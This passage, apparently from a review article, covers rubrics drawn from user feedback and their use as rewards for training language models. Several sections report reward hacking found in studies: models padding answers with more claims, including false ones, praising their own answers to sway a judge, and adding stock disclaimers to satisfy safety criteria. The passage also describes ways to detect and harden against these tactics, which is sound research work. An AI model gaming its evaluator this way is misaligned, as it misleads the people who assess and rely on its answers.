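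The scoring also favours the learned rubrics, because a model wrote the training comments from the same reference rubrics that Yoshida and colleagues used to score the revised texts. The experiment therefore shows that useful criteria can be recovered from comments based on them. It leaves open whether actual reviewers would prefer the revised texts and whether the original comments would have guided the revision just as well.

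### Choosing and correcting training data

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a mistake in the criteria is harder to find and undo than a bad line in a prompt. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent that carries out tasks on websites. In each of three rounds, they collected comments on 18 records, derived metrics from them, and fine-tuned the agent on the sampled records with total scores in the top 10%. The agent's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark rose from 34.8% to 39.7%, but the results table again has no margins of error.

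For comparison, they selected records with an LLM judge that considered only whether the agent had completed its task, and this brought no significant improvement. This is a better baseline than the one in the game experiment, but the starting agent had already learned from records selected this way, so it may have had little more to learn from another round.

Movva and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by reversing a preference they didn't want a model to learn. WIMHF had shown that Chatbot Arena's users tended to reject answers that refused a request, often when the other answer contained harmful content. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on these choices and tested it on RewardBench 2. On the safety questions, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was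 strongest and retrained the model. With 1,000 reversed labels, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other abilities stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

This is good evidence that an explicit criterion can help developers find harmful training data, but not that WIMHF was necessary, since a general safety classifier might have found many of the same pairs. At 46.2% accuracy, the reward model is also still wrong on more than half of the safety questions. Because the developers overruled the users, the result measures agreement with a safety benchmark, not user satisfaction.

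Movva and colleagues also used a feature to personalise predictions. In Community Alignment, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and people differed more on this than on any other feature. Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model of preferences to the half of the annotators who had contributed least. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight for paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, this raised the AUC on the person's other choices by up to 1.1%.

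The gain is small but statistically significant, and it comes from changing a single weight. With fewer conversations, choosing those in which the answers differed most in format worked better than choosing at random. The main advantage is control, because a developer can let users have paragraphs without also tailoring the political content of answers to them, which is hard to guarantee with an ordinary reward model. The test measured how well the model predicted choices, so it doesn't show whether users would notice the difference in the answers they get.

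### Using criteria as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a rubric, an LLM judge checks each answer against each criterion, and the program usually calculates a weighted sum of the results.

A single rubric for all prompts may be too general for this purpose. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because the generic ones missed what a particular prompt required. A rubric induced from feedback on one product is less generic, but a criterion such as "states what each item costs" still doesn't check whether a response meets a traveller's request for step-free access. The team would need to combine the induced criteria with some drawn from each request.

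A fixed rubric can also go out of date as the model learns. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with criteria that people wrote for each prompt and adds new ones during training:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt. A comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from one step earlier, writes eight more.
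2. The program pairs them up. For each pair, a language model (o3-mini) looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. Every new criterion has to refer to something in one of the two answers.
3. The language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge (GPT-4.1-mini) scores the trained model's answers with the old and new criteria together.
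5. Training shifts the model towards the answers that scored above the group's average, and the loop starts again with other prompts.

One of the paper's examples shows most clearly why new criteria are needed. The prompt is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. An answer that praises itself might too, since a phrase like "the following advice is the most relevant" can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant.

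Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for filling such gaps:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √( E‖∇ log π‖² ) · ‖w_I‖₁

g_U is the direction in which a training step would move the model if the reward included everything that matters, and g_R is the direction with the existing rubric. The first factor on the right depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. The second, ‖w_I‖₁, is the total weight of the missing criteria. An answer either meets a missing criterion or it doesn't, so each can make the reward wrong by at most its own weight. If the travel rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 2 and 1, the reward for an itinerary can be off by at most 3 points. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the judge makes no errors and that every written criterion matters. A new criterion that users don't care about would add its own error.

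The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns show win rates in percent, as judged by language models, after training on general prompts. The last column shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after training on expert prompts.

| Criteria used for training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
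| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Written by o3-mini in advance | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| People's, plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| People's, plus new ones from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| People's, plus new ones from pairs with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
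| People's, plus new ones from pairs with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics has the best result in every column. Compared with human-written criteria alone, it raises the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points, but the length-adjusted rate by only up to 3.5. Human-written criteria alone add 16.4 points to the ordinary win rate and nothing to the adjusted one. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from longer answers. The tables give no margins of error, and the 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four of its 198 questions.

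Criteria from pairs of answers did better than criteria from single answers, and Rezaei and colleagues credit the pairs. But the single answers came from the original model, so only the pairs gave o3-mini examples of the model's behavior at that stage of training. This may matter more than the comparison itself.

No user takes part in this loop. People wrote the initial rubrics, but o3-mini makes all the comparisons during training, and language models judge most of the results. A criterion that emerges from the loop therefore describes a difference that mattered in o3-mini's comparisons. AutoLibra's rounds on Baba-Is-AI are closer to a human version of the loop, because people commented on new records after each revision. This revealed faults that had not been visible before. For instance, a metric for interacting with immovable objects appeared only in the last round, when the agent no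 longer wandered at random.

Updating a rubric during training doesn't always help. *RubricOpt* (2026) revised a rubric in response to the trained model's failures and kept the preference data the same. The results were mixed compared with continued training on the unchanged rubric.

### How training exposes gaps in a rubric

A rubric can rank ordinary outputs well and still fail as a reward, because training produces outputs its writers didn't anticipate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this happens. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

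To find the judge's errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

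The judges' 53,447 errors were mostly of three kinds, each accounting for about a third. The judges accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or gave credit for a related point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in similar proportions. In the largest group, 33% of the errors, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. A team can reduce these errors by splitting such criteria in two, for example by separating "states the price and says what it includes" into one criterion for the price and another for what it includes.

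A better judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, even after training with the strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, these were the average changes after training:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change |
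|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can meet many safety criteria by attaching a standard disclaimer. The evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the judges without a rubric were also language models.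 Still, the change in conciseness is large, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

User feedback could supply the criteria these rubrics lacked, which are things an answer should avoid. Users who type a remark complain much more often than they praise, with comments such as "too long", "that's not what I asked" and "this museum closed years ago". Nobody seems to have tested whether a rubric induced from complaints is harder to exploit.

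Even a complete rubric can fail because of how it combines its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose "the traveller can keep to the timetable" has a weight of 3, and prices, clear headings and restaurant tips each have a weight of 2. An itinerary that has an impossible transfer but meets the other three criteria scores 6/9, or 0.67. One with a workable timetable and prices, but no clear headings or tips, scores 5/9, or 0.56. If the team combines the timetable and prices into one item with a weight of 5, which an itinerary earns only by meeting both, the first itinerary's score drops to 0.44 and the second's stays at 0.56.

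Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in rubrics before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

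RubricArmor is a method that repeatedly looks for flaws in a rubric and repairs them. A model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the answer gets full marks, a separate judge decides whether it has a serious defect. A repair model then changes the rubric, and RubricArmor keeps the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no change.

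Across nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics from RubricArmor picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better wording rather than longer lists.

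Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train three small models. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those adjusted for length or style. Many of its leads are small, though, and the results table has no margins of error. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RubricArmor's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best competitor and 28.9% before training.

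RubricArmor derives its rubrics from users' queries, not their feedback on the answers, but a travel team could still use the attack to test an induced rubric. For example, an itinerary with invented prices meets "states what each item costs". The repair might be "gives prices that match the venue's published ones", which only a judge with access to those prices could check. The team should record that this criterion came from an attack, since no traveller asked for it. It would also be sensible to show travellers some of the bad itineraries, because RubricArmor relies on a language model to decide what counts as a defect, and that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

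Rubrics also improve when the model that writes them sees actual outputs. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o judged 350 difficult pairs of answers. It picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when the model writing the rubric had seen eight sample answers, and to 73.3% after further refinement, which mainly split up criteria that too many of the samples met. Criteria induced from user feedback should have some of the same advantage, because that feedback is always about actual outputs, but the rubrics in this study did not draw on any feedback.

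During training, a team can watch for exploitation by scoring some outputs twice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge credits. If that share grows, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. This method doesn't catch gaps in the rubric, because both judges use the same criteria. To find those gaps, someone has to compare outputs without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did.

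Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stopped narrowing or widened within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

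### An experiment that would settle whether the criteria are useful

None of these experiments shows that deriving criteria from user feedback leads to better answers for users. A team could test this by improving three copies of the same assistant, one with criteria derived from feedback, one with criteria written by experts, and one with the raw feedback given directly to the optimiser. All three would use the same model, optimiser and number of trial runs. Users who had not supplied any of the feedback would then compare the answers in random order, without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

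The comparison with the copy given raw feedback matters most. Induced criteria contain only what was in the feedback and what a model added to it, so a capable optimiser might do just as well with the raw comments. If it did, the criteria could still be useful because people can read and correct them, but they would not improve the system more than the comments do. Comparison with the copy given expert criteria would show whether the feedback is worth collecting.

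The experiment needs a manageable number of comparisons. If users prefer one version to another 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. A preference of 55% needs about 800. Comparing all three versions with each other triples these numbers. The team should also derive the induced criteria several times and use each rubric to improve a separate copy of the system, since a single run may produce an unusually good or bad rubric. It should ask some users again after their trips, because an itinerary that looks best on screen may not work well on the trip itself.

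No published study appears to have done this, though several include parts of the design. OnlineRubrics compares human-written criteria with model-written ones and with a mixture, but it uses neither raw feedback nor human users as judges. *Writer-R1* (2026) comes close to the comparison with experts. It had models revise their writing using criteria either from a small rubric generator or curated by people. The results were equal for one of the three writing models. For the other two, revisions made with the generated criteria scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher on an automatic measure, where scores were about 0.85. The generator had learned from another model's rubrics, not from users' reactions.

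Bai and colleagues had people revise essays with iRULER and with simpler tools, and those who used iRULER found it more helpful and closer to their own judgment. But the users wrote the criteria themselves, and a language model scored the essays. The best comparison of criteria with raw feedback is still the small test at the Japanese property company, where a model did slightly better with derived rules than with the original comments. That test measured how well the model reviewed code and did not check whether the company's software improved.
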